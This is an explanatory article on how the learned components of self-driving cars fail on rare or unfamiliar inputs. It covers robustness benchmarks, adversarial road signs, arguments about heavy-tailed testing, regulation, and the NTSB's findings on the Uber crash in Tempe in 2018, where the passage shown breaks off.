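# Failures of learned self-driving systems on rare inputs, and their effect on deployment and research

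## How a self-driving car works and which parts are learned

A self-driving car uses sensors and software in place of a driver to detect what is on the road and to steer, accelerate and brake. Universities began building experimental versions in the 1980s. Several companies now run robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody behind the wheel, in parts of some cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, reported a total of more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many ordinary cars have a more limited system that steers and brakes while the driver keeps watch.

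Much of the software that drives the car comes from machine learning. Engineers collect a very large number of recorded examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples, so nobody has to specify what a cyclist looks like. Parts of the software made this way are called learned components. Other parts follow rules that engineers wrote, such as a rule to stop at a red light. A learned component tends to work well in situations that resemble its training data, but there is no guarantee that it will work in others, and traffic keeps producing situations that are rare or absent in that data. Hand-written rules can go wrong because the software follows them exactly, even in situations the engineers did not consider.

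### One obstacle, stage by stage

Suppose that a ball rolls into the street from between two parked cars. The approaching car has a modular design, meaning a chain of separate programs in which each passes its result to the next. (The ball comes from *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), which uses it to bring out a weakness of such chains.)

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can capture the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed well, and it keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo combines all three and argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale, though the company has a stake in that long-running dispute. Turning raw signals into images and clouds of points is mostly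 conventional engineering. Many cars also carry a detailed map, and a program compares the sensor data with it to work out where the car is.

The learned part begins with detection. A neural network processes the image or point cloud and marks each object it finds, commonly with a three-dimensional box. Classification then labels each object, for example as a car, pedestrian or cyclist, and the same network often does both. Engineers choose the list of possible labels. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* points out that they must first decide to include "ball" among the detectable objects. If they leave it out, the network may misclassify a ball, mark it as unknown or miss it. Engineers also typically set the confidence score below which the software discards a detection.

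One box carries no information about motion. Tracking supplies it by linking the boxes from successive moments into a path, and here hand-written code has traditionally done most of the work, although learned trackers exist. The classic tool is the Kalman filter, which makes a forecast and then corrects it. If $x$ is the ball's last estimated distance from the kerb, $v$ its speed, $\Delta t$ the time between two measurements and $z$ the new measurement, the position update is

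$$x_{\text{new}} = (x + v\,\Delta t) + K\,\bigl[z - (x + v\,\Delta t)\bigr]$$

The number $K$, between 0 and 1 in this simple case, sets how much weight the new measurement gets relative to the forecast. Suppose the ball was 1.00 metre from the kerb and rolling at 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the forecast is 1.20 metres. If the detector reports 1.30 and $K$ is 0.4, the new estimate is 1.24. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way. Before any of this, the system needs one rule for whether the new box belongs to the old ball and another for what happens to the ball's history if its label changes. The second rule mattered a great deal in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

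Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. The simplest hand-written version assumes that everything keeps its present speed and direction, which is reasonable for a ball but poor for a pedestrian at a kerb, so developers have moved towards learned models. According to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), older models took in a map drawn as an image together with the past movements of each road user, while newer ones encode the map as lines and use Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a Waymo model that is closer still to a language model, since it treats a trajectory as a sentence whose words are small movements. These methods help little if the only input is the ball's own track, which contains no hint that a child may run after it. The system can predict the child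 only if a model learned that possibility from data or an engineer wrote it in.

The planner then selects the car's own path. A common hand-written design generates many candidate paths, rejects those that break a hard limit, and gives each remaining path $\tau$ a cost:

$$C(\tau) = w_1 \cdot \text{risk} + w_2 \cdot \text{discomfort} + w_3 \cdot \text{delay}$$

The car takes the path with the lowest weighted sum. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ reflect someone's judgement of how hard a jolt is acceptable for a given gain in safety, and that judgement depends on the place. Braking hard for a ball is sensible on a residential street but risks a rear-end collision on a motorway. Planning long relied on rules of this kind, but learned planners are now common in research, and Waymo uses one on the road.

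The final stage, control, converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers usually write this stage by hand, using feedback formulas from ordinary control engineering.

### From a chain of modules to one trained model

The modular design is the older one. *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020) notes that many teams adopted it in the robot-car races run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers can inspect what passes between its stages. If the car hits the ball, they can check whether the ball had a box, what label the box had and where the predicted path led. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists this ability to find the root cause of an error among the design's main advantages.

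The drawback of splitting driving into stages is that errors in one stage carry into the next. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that later stages have to correct wrong outputs from earlier ones, but often can't, because once the detector has reduced the scene to boxes, they have no access to whatever the boxes leave out. The stages may also be optimized for different goals. For example, a team can improve its detector's score on objects that make no difference to the drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason researchers turned to end-to-end systems.

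The alternative is the end-to-end model, a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or directly into steering and speed. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main ways to train one. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce what human drivers did. One early imitation-learning system took a camera image, measurements from the car and a high-level command, and returned a driving action. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, usually in simulation, and learns from a score that rewards good driving.

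An end-to-end model can in principle learn to slow down for the ball even though no engineer put "ball" on a list. But expert drivers do not steer towards the pavement, so their recordings contain no examples of that situation, as *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* observes. A model that drifts there therefore has nothing to imitate. End-to-end models are also harder to inspect because, as *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) explains, nobody can cleanly separate the parts of the network that extract features from the parts that control the car.

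Sources disagree about which design copes better with the unexpected. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* credits end-to-end models with superior robustness because they have no long chain in which errors can build up. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told the news site Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky, because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot start its answer over (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He was talking about his competitors, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. The two claims also conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns how often the model produces a bad path and the second concerns whether anything catches that path afterwards.

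In practice the designs have converged. Waymo (2024) presented EMMA, a research model that converts sensor data directly into trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA's developers conceded it had poor spatial reasoning and high computing costs. Waymo's commercial cars use a hybrid design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A learned decoder then predicts the movements of other road users and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo trains the whole system end to end, but the system still produces explicit objects and road layouts that engineers can check, and a separate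 validation layer tests each trajectory before the car follows it. Understanding AI therefore considers Waymo's and Tesla's systems broadly similar.

These descriptions come mostly from Waymo. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, read the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after Waymo's cars had been in deadly incidents with pets. Even if the descriptions are accurate, they don't make clear which code is learned and which is hand-written. Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" but, in the same passage, describes it as a check against hard physical constraints and traffic laws.

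### Who is driving, and where

Who is responsible for the driving depends on the kind of system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference, is a standard from an association of vehicle engineers that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. In either case a human must supervise and remains responsible. These two levels are known as driver assistance, and Tesla has sold its "Full Self-Driving" option as a Level 2 product despite the name.

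At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task, and SAE International calls them an automated driving system. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so if it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive without human help on any road that a human driver can manage, and no company has built one.

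The levels describe the role the designers intended, even if people use the system differently. A person who ignores the road while a Level 1 or 2 system is running still counts as the driver.

Levels 3 and 4 apply only within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. These conditions differed widely between Cruise and Waymo in California's first permits to charge fares. According to Insurance Journal's *California Allows Cruise, Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2022), in early 2022 Cruise, then a unit of General Motors, could operate on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could drive at up to 65 miles per hour in parts of two counties. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

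Limiting a car to a narrow domain removes many difficult situations, but it cannot exclude rare events, because a domain is defined by general conditions and rare events occur within them. When a driverless car cannot resolve a situation, operators provide remote assistance, in which a remote helper gives advice while the car continues to drive itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The helper looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

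### Who can investigate, recall or withdraw a permit

Two U.S. federal agencies deal with self-driving cars, and their powers barely overlap. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority* provision, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chooses which highway crashes to investigate and establishes their facts and probable cause. Its *Office of Highway Safety* lists automated vehicles among its subjects. Investigations commonly take 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *Highway Accident* page. The board then issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce.

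The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and has enforcement powers. In guidance on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) said that software and software updates count as vehicle equipment, so a dangerous flaw in them is a safety defect, just as it would be in a mechanical part. The manufacturer must report such a defect, and if it does not act, the agency can order a recall, which is a formal notice of the defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update that the operator installs on its own fleet, sometimes before the public hears of the recall, so it is hard to judge how serious a fault was from the word "recall" alone. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes, most recently under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

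States grant permission to operate self-driving cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows the vehicles on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger transport. A company needs the DMV's permit before it can apply to carry passengers, according to the background in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which was still a proposal in September 2026.

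Until 2026, California's DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules let it reduce the company's fleet size, operating area or hours instead. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says police can do this from 1 July 2026, but the California State Assembly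 paper says from 1 January.

### Three questions about any failure

Suppose now that the car hits the child who ran after the ball. "The AI failed" would be a poor description, because at least three different things may have gone wrong, and each calls for a different remedy:

- Did a learned component err? The detector may have missed the child, or the prediction model may have put the child on the wrong path.
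- Did a hand-written rule turn the error into harm? A rule may have deleted the child's track after one missed frame, or delayed the brakes to avoid false alarms.
- Did a human or organisational safeguard fail? A safety driver may have looked away, or managers may have approved the street without enough testing.

A self-driving car can fail without a learned part being at fault. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. According to an investigation cited in the California State Assembly paper, a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location, which shut down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Nothing in that account suggests that a trained model was involved.

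Public records often don't identify which part of a self-driving car failed. This is partly because NHTSA can legally establish a defect from a record of failures alone, without any engineering explanation, so a recall may describe what the car did and never identify the component. NHTSA collects crash reports for the narrower purpose of finding patterns that may indicate a defect, and it warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values. When a document blames "the software", there may be no public information about which component failed or whether it was learned, and any answer based on the car's general architecture is a guess.

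### Chronology

- **2012:** California's legislature permits tests on public roads with a driver in the car.
- **2014:** SAE International publishes its first levels of automation, and the California DMV issues rules for testing.
- **2016:** NHTSA states that its power over safety defects extends to self-driving software.
- **2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March; California's rules for driverless cars take effect in April.
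- **2020:** Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area.
- **2021:** NHTSA begins to collect crash reports from operators and manufacturers.
- **2022:** California lets Cruise and Waymo charge fares with a safety driver aboard.
- **2023:** The CPUC approves expanded driverless service for both companies in August; in October a Cruise car drags a pedestrian, and Cruise loses its driverless permits.
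- **2025:** NHTSA's amended crash-reporting order takes effect on 16 June.
- **2026:** California adopts its new rules on 28 April.

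## Unfamiliar inputs and the heavy tail of rare events

A learned component is fragile if its performance falls sharply under a change that a competent driver would handle, such as light snow or a lorry lying on its side. This definition excludes conditions that would also defeat a driver, such as fog too thick for anyone or any camera-based detector to see through.

### Shifts, rare inputs, attacks and faults

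Engineers and companies use the phrase "edge case" for several problems with different causes and remedies. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety, gives the example of a company that collects data only on sunny days and then drives in the rain. The shift can be subtler, and a model trained on plenty of dry roads and plenty of wet ones may still mishandle a damp one. Once engineers notice a shift, they at least know what data to collect.

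A natural rare input is harder to plan for. It belongs to the ordinary traffic that the training data should represent, but it happens so seldom that the data contain few or no examples. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no grand prize, although the grand prize exists and matters most. A rare input can be a rare combination of things that are each common in training data, such as poles, people and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round.

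An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail, such as a road sign with carefully chosen stickers. How often a car meets one depends on people's motives, so test mileage is a poor guide to the risk. A sensor fault makes the measurements wrong, even though the scene may be ordinary. Software between the sensor and the model can cause the same problem. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) listed stale data and clocks that run backwards among the problems found in tests of robot software.

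These categories overlap. Haze and an unfocused lens both blur an image, and the detector receives much the same pixels from each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places a well-known experiment on odd poses at the boundary between attacks and unfamiliar natural inputs. The experimenters searched for poses that would fool a network, but an accident could produce some of them.

### Detectors in fog, snow and darkness

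Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, took standard test photographs and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity each. The detectors had trained on none of these. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the real objects, reports few false ones and draws its boxes tightly. If $P_{c,s}$ is the score under damage of type $c$ at severity $s$, the overall result is the plain mean of all 75 combinations:

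$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

On the street scenes in Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, fell from a score of 36.4 on clean images to 12.2, about a third of the original. On everyday photographs, it kept about half its score.

Cars rarely meet heavy pixel noise, so this mean is a poor estimate for any particular drive. The separate fog test is more relevant. With realistic simulated fog at three densities, the same detector scored 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. On real images the losses were smaller. A detector trained only on clear weather kept 99.3% of its score on images labelled rainy and 84.9% on snowy ones, and one trained only on daytime images kept 71.7% at night. Michaelis and colleagues warn that many of the "rainy" images show wet roads and no falling rain, so the rain figure is probably too high. Night is not a rare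 event, so the night result is a case of distribution shift, which a company can reduce by recording training images at night.

How bad an image looks to a person only weakly predicts how much it harms a detector's performance. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local shapes intact, while one type of noise does great damage by altering only a few pixels. Engineers therefore can't rely on how images look to them to decide which conditions need testing.

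Michaelis and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy, which was to add copies of the training images repainted with the textures of random paintings. This pushes a network to rely more on shape. The score rose from 12.2 to 17.2 on damaged images of street scenes and from 18.7 to 26.2 in the densest fog, with almost no loss on clean images. The training images still included no fog, so this is some evidence that robustness can extend to conditions that developers did not prepare for.

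Detectors have improved considerably since then. *COCO-O* (2023) tested more than 100 of them on natural shifts and found a large gain from foundation models, which are big networks first trained on very broad data. The backbone, which turns pixels into features, mattered most. Switching to the newer transformer design for detection brought no gain by itself. *FR-DETR* (2026) reports that larger backbones hold up better in bad weather and that lightweight ones have the most to gain from special methods. This is a problem for cars, which have to run a detector many times a second on limited hardware.

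Modern detectors still perform worse in conditions missing from their training data, though. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the performance of modern detectors of several designs that were trained only on clear daytime scenes dropped by as much as 62.90% at night. This experiment measures the effect of leaving a condition out of training entirely, so the figure is not an estimate for a robotaxi whose operator has years of night recordings and whose lidar works in the dark.

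### Familiar objects in odd poses

Bad weather degrades the whole image, but networks can also fail on sharp images of familiar objects in unusual poses. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 network correctly labelled 83% of the renders from ordinary angles, slightly better than its record on real photographs, so the renders were not the problem. Alcorn and colleagues then rotated and shifted each object at random. For the median object, the network gave the right label in only 3.09% of poses. Tipping an object by about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose was typically enough to produce an error.

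Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs also misclassified more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, got 75.5% of them wrong. One explanation Alcorn and colleagues offer is that people photograph buses standing on the road, so the networks learned what a bus looks like from such photographs.

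The 3% figure does not apply directly to driving, because the random poses include ones a car will almost never meet, such as a bus hanging upside down in mid-air. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider naming an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. A car also needs to detect that something large and solid is in its lane, which lidar can often do without picking the right label out of 1,000.

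Later networks did much better. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 of them on objects rotated about one axis. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average compared with upright objects, and by 14.5% for the best network, which had trained on 300 million images. On real footage of objects from many sides, the average drop was only 5.2%. But when Abbas and Deny rotated and rescaled the same object, the chance of a correct answer was roughly the product of the chances under each change alone. A network with 80% accuracy under each change would get about 64% under both, which is a problem if rare situations often combine several changes.

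*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also tested people. The task was to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, the best vision-only network 70.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, 97.7%. The accuracy of that year's GPT-4 and Claude models still dropped markedly. The test was somewhat unfair to networks because another network had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated images. On the rest, the best vision-only network scored 82%.

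People lost most of their advantage when Ollikka and colleagues flashed the image for 40 or 150 milliseconds. Drivers usually have longer, but not always much longer. The Gemini result shows that a learned model can come close to human performance on this test, but not that a car can, since the researchers queried Gemini over the internet and a car has to identify objects in a fraction of a second with its own computer.

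### Altered road signs

Attackers can change a road sign's surface to try to hide it from a camera, or try to make the camera detect a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Attacks that work in the laboratory have mostly failed on commercial cars, however. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published sign-hiding methods on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The few attacks that worked did so reliably. One likely reason for the low success rate is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so a single correct detection defeats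 the attack. The same memory is a drawback if the car detects a false sign. Wang and colleagues tested driver-assistance features, not robotaxis, but their result is a good reason not to treat one component's failure rate as the whole car's.

### A hazard that the model registers but does not brake for

A car can also fail when its perception works. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning in words and then generates a trajectory. In a simulator, they built pairs of scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into the space it occupied.

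Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal representation of the images contained information about the obstacle. A simple linear classifier fitted to that representation could tell blocked roads from empty ones almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The information was therefore present, although this doesn't prove that the planning stage used it. The model's written reasoning also had little influence on the plan. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

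The plan mostly followed the car's own recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Cercola and colleagues also report that, in 273 real recorded scenes, the planned distance correlated with speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the nearest object ahead (0.009). This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which wouldn't much affect a good driver's plan either.

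A car that plans a trajectory leading to a crash might still correct itself on the way, so Cercola and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions determine what it meets next. They used simulated reconstructions of real drives and made the car in front stop. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the stopped car in 13. It did not hit the car in front in any of these scenes when that car kept driving.

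The model was able to brake properly. The researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position and, as it generated the trajectory, added a penalty for travelling past a safe stopping point. Without retraining, the 13 collisions fell to zero, and the share of bad trajectories in the paired scenes fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures came at 8 metres, where there was no longer room to stop. The obstacle's exact position is not available in a real car. Position estimates read from the model's own representation worked well on new streets in the same simulator but not in a different simulator.

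The paper is a preprint, all its hazards are simulated, and it covers research models rather than the software in any robotaxi. Smaller checks on two other models suggest that the problem isn't unique to Alpamayo. One of them, Senna, selected slowing or stopping in 12% of scenes whether or not there was an obstacle. The training data is a plausible cause. Human drivers brake early, so recordings rarely show a car still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. In nearly all other moments, recent speed predicts the next few seconds very well, so a model that learns to copy it will score well on average.

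### How much a billion test miles can reveal

The obvious way to deal with rare situations that cause failures is to drive until each one turns up and then fix it. Koopman showed when this works with a short calculation that compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, a test car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and the company drives a billion miles and then fixes every kind of surprise it met. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

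| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles per surprise of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles per surprise of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during 1 billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds met at least once | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

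To see where the numbers come from, let there be $N$ kinds, each of which occurs once per $m$ miles, and let the company drive $T$ miles. It will meet each kind $T/m$ times on average. If surprises occur independently, the chance of never meeting a given kind is $e^{-T/m}$, so after perfect fixes the remaining rate of surprises per mile is

$$\frac{N}{m}\,e^{-T/m}$$

With few kinds, $T/m$ is 10, so the company sees each kind about ten times and has almost no chance of missing one. With many kinds, $T/m$ is 0.01, so 99% of the kinds never appear and fixing the other 1% barely changes the rate. To cut the rate to a tenth, the company would have to drive about 230 million miles before making its fixes if there are few kinds, and about 230 billion if there are many.

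The world with many kinds of surprise has a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of events, each very rare, together make up a substantial share of the total. Koopman's abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The calculation favors developers by assuming that every fix works. In his later essay, Koopman doubts this and suspects that bad habits may be especially hard to train out of end-to-end models. All the numbers, including one surprise per million miles and 100,000 kinds of surprise, are made up for illustration.

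### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes training harder. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng define the curse as the problem of safety-critical events being so rare that most available data contain very little information about them, with that little hidden among data from ordinary driving.

Their argument concerns the way neural networks learn. At each step the training procedure takes a batch of examples and estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers. Suppose that only a share $p$ of the examples is safety-critical, and that the ordinary ones push in various directions that cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add no useful signal, but they do add noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

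$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{estimate from all examples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{estimate from critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the estimate is at least a million times noisier than it needs to be. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm ($r = -\log_{10} p$), so the noise grows at least in inverse proportion to $p$, the frequency of critical events. When $p$ is one in a million, about 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 examples contain no critical example.

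Examples of dangerous encounters become scarcer as a system improves. Suppose a fleet has one dangerous encounter per 10,000 miles, so a million miles yield 100 examples to learn from. If engineers make the cars 100 times safer, the same million miles yield one example. Each further gain in safety therefore takes more driving than the last, unless the engineers find examples some other way.

According to Liu and Feng, ordinary methods for unbalanced data typically handle a ratio of up to about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Training on the critical events alone would remove most of the noise, but someone first has to define and find those events. Simulation helps find them. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, steered simulated motorway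 traffic towards accidents and evaluated a driving system 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation would have. However, Koopman notes that a simulator only tests things that people thought of.

Liu and Feng say that it isn't essential whether the distribution has a long tail. This is compatible with Koopman's argument, because the two concern different quantities. Both of Koopman's worlds have one surprise per million miles, so the curse of rarity is about equally strong in both. The number of kinds of surprise determines whether an example found today will help with a later one.

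### Whether the argument holds

Koopman's calculation assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others, but learned models are attractive because they can generalise. Fixing one kind might fix a whole family of related kinds. If the 100,000 kinds fall into families of 10, a billion test miles improve the rate only to one surprise per 1.1 million miles. With families of 100, the rate becomes one per 2.7 million. With families of 1,000, there are effectively 100 kinds again, and the plan of driving and fixing succeeds. The effective number of kinds therefore depends on the model as well as the road, and the dispute is about how many kinds a typical fix covers.

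The evidence on that point is mixed. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on odd poses of their 30 objects, its error on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On objects not seen in training, the error only fell from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the retraining barely generalised. But the network was AlexNet, which is old and small. The gains from painted textures, larger training sets and models like Gemini all suggest wider generalisation. Liu and Feng add that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which suggests that a good enough reasoner doesn't need an example of every situation. However, the strongest evidence for wide generalisation so far comes from tests of recognition, and Alpamayo's trouble with stopped cars arose at a later stage.

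A car could also operate without handling every surprise if it detected situations it couldn't interpret and stopped or called for remote assistance. This would work no matter how many kinds of surprise there are. If a car detected 90% of surprises and stopped safely each time, the dangerous ones would occur once per 10 million miles in both of Koopman's worlds. He accepts this approach and argues that robotaxis currently need it outside very restricted conditions.

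Learned systems have difficulty recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Koopman warns that they tend to be overconfident on inputs outside their training data. Alcorn and colleagues found that confidence was somewhat informative, typically 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, but the network they tested still gave their 30 objects 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of 0.7 or more. False alarms are also a problem. If a car meets a real surprise once per million miles and raises a false alarm once per thousand miles, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real surprise. Each false alarm may leave the car standing in traffic, and stopping is not always safe, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway.

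Nobody has established the shape of the tail. Koopman's slide includes a question mark in the phrase "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In his later essay he expects, as a matter of expert judgement rather than measurement, that training for a heavy tail will remain a problem for the foreseeable future. He thinks the useful question is whether companies can catch enough of the rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

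A company could learn something about the tail from its own test records. Both worlds produce about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every surprise is a repeat by the end if there are few kinds, and nearly every one is new if there are many. In a standard estimate from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the rate of surprises of kinds not yet seen is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. With many kinds, about 990 would have appeared exactly once in a billion miles, which gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, matching the table. The estimate depends on a consistent rule for when two surprises count as the same kind, and engineers who want to declare a problem fixed have some incentive to define kinds broadly. It also applies only to conditions during the test, and new vehicles, road layouts and habits keep adding kinds of surprise that did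 not exist then.

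## The Tempe crash of 2018: unstable classification and lost tracking history

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. Herzberg's death was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber gave investigators the car's data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, report HAR-19/03) lists the software's labels, predictions and actions to a tenth of a second.

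### The car did detect her

The common but mistaken claim that the car failed to detect Herzberg stems from early police accounts. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that any driver would have struggled to avoid her. The police then released dashboard video in which she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The video makes the road look much darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found considerably better visibility, and in a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away.

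The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres, and the software kept tracking her until the crash. It never labelled her a pedestrian, though. (NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 put the first detection at about 6 seconds, a figure that still circulates.) After the first radar detection, all the labels came from lidar:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
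|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Along the left lane or stationary, switching with the label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
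| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

### How each new label erased her movement

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along the lane.

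According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's label. Without that history, it had no estimate of Herzberg's speed or direction, and after every change except the last it predicted that she would stay where she was.

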